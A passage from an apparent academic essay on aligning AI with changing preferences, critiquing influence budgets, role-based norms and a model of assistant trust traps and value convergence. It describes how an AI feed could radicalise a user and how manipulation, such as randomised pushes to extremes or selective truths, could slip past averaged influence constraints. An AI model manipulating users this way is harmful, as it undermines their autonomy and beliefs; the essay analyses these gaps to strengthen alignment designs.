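where B is an influence budget and δ_max limits the distance at any one time. Put natural Bob at 0 and influenced Bob at 1, and let the baseline be inaction. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for three steps, the distances are 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 3. A budget of 2 would rule this out, however pleased Bob was afterwards. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana three times, since her distances are the same. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting and suggest a human tutor for education. A human trainer could play the same role for Diana,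 but the designer would then be using the choice of baseline to decide how much influence is acceptable.

The formulas also have effects that their description doesn't suggest. δ_max limits how far the person can be from the baseline, however slowly they got there, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The budget adds up the distance from the baseline at each step, so even a small permanent change eventually exhausts it. A lasting shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 2 in 20 steps.

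Using averages creates a more serious gap. Suppose political attitudes run from −1 to 1, and a person would stay at 0 under the baseline. If a system tosses a coin to decide which extreme to push them to, their expected attitude is still 0, so the measured influence is zero even though the system is certain to make them an extremist. Comparing the full probability distributions would solve this.

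The epistemic integrity criterion best distinguishes the conspiracy feed from the trainer, because the feed spreads falsehoods. But it covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, and it doesn't rule out Alice's assistant drawing her attention away from her health without saying anything false.

Kanwal and Tran want a system to preserve a person's options when it is unsure of their preferences, including their capacity to think and value differently later. They give no formula for this empowerment. But the constraint weakens as the system becomes more confident, and a thoroughly converted Bob may give very consistent feedback, so manipulation can remove the uncertainty that was supposed to protect him.

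A patient system that used only selected truths, stayed within its influence budget and left the person content could satisfy at least the first four constraints. Kanwal and Tran do not claim to have found the one correct set of constraints. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a path of addiction, violence or discrimination. Adaptive preferences raise the same difficulty.

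### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should align AI systems with the normative standards appropriate to the systems' social roles, instead of with anyone's preferences. They also argue that the people concerned should negotiate and agree on those standards. A trainer app would then have to behave like a good trainer, and a news feed like a good news service.

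This handles the original pair of cases well. Encouraging reluctant clients is part of a trainer's job, while a news service should not spread falsehoods. Roles therefore distinguish the cases even though Bob's and Diana's ratings are the same. Roles also help with Alice's case. A waiter would bring her the burger, a dietician would remind her of her plan, and a friend who had promised to hold her to it might refuse to order.

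A general-purpose assistant may be expected to act as waiter, dietician and friend on the same day, and no established practice settles which role applies. Many professional norms also depend on the client's preferences. A good trainer stops when a client really wants to stop, so the app still has to decide whether tired Diana's refusal counts. Kanwal and Tran note that medicine addresses this question, since accounts of informed consent distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. But such rules were developed for human professionals and may not suit a system that talks to someone every day for years.

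*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related case for "thick" models of value, which describe more of what people care about than a list of preferences does. In its example, a user wants meaningful connection. A recommender system reduces this to engagement, its company to daily active users, and the market to quarterly revenue. Norms of friendship could help a designer notice what these numbers omit. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what a coherent system would look like but not how to train or control one.

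The norms people agree on can also depend on when they agree. If people have used AI companions since childhood, those companions may have shaped what they expect of a friend. Their consent to the norms of companionship would then have the same weakness as Bob's approval of his feed after he has been influenced. The role-based approach includes facts about legitimacy that individual ratings omit, but it moves part of the problem from one person's changing preferences to a society's changing norms.

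### Changes in a whole society

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP to societies by letting θ_t stand for a group's collective preferences. Earlier and later versions of a society may then disagree, as the two versions of Bob do. A system that served the prevailing values of a slave-owning society would have resisted abolition, but one that served whatever values came next would not have resisted a change for the worse.

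In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the probability that someone with values V uses an assistant whose estimate of those values is M is

exp(−γ × ‖V − M‖²)

so people trust an assistant that matches them. The benefit they get from acting on their values is

exp(−β × ‖V − E‖²)

where E again stands for the values that work best in current conditions. The assistant's benefit has the same form, with M in place of V.

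Suppose β and γ are both 1, the estimate matches the person exactly, and each is at a distance of 2 from E. The person then uses the assistant with probability 1, but the benefit is exp(−4), or about 0.02 out of a possible 1. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A company that judged its assistant by usage would consider it successful despite the low benefit.

People in the model also move towards the average values of their neighbours. Consider two people from communities whose conditions favour different values, and let G be the distance between those values. Each person is the other's only neighbour. If people learn from their own surroundings at rate w and copy each other at rate s, the equations imply that the distance between the two people settles at

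wG / (w + 2s)

With w at 0.05 and s at 0.1, they keep only 20% of the original difference. Assistants that still update don't affect this result, because their estimates end up matching their users.

Now suppose that each assistant never updates the estimate it made when the two people were a distance G apart, and pulls its user towards that estimate with strength 0.1. The distance between the two people settles at about 43% of G. An outdated assistant causes lock-in, but in this case it also protects people from pressure to conform. Whether that protection is welcome depends on whether the pressure or the original difference was more objectionable. This question may soon matter in practice, since Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse overall.

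In the model, E changes independently of the assistants, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the conditions that give values their meaning. For example, once millions of people use AI to write, whether a text has a human author becomes an ethical question that didn't exist when designers specified the system's values. The paper adds that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve this, because people express those preferences in the old concepts. That claim seems too strong, since people also invent concepts and can use them in later feedback. But designers would have to notice the new concepts and give people a way to express them.

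E may change because people discover that a common practice is cruel, or because a government begins to punish dissent. The equations are the same in both cases, and people who adapt are better off by the model's measure. To help people adapt to the first change and resist the second, an assistant would need to know what caused each.
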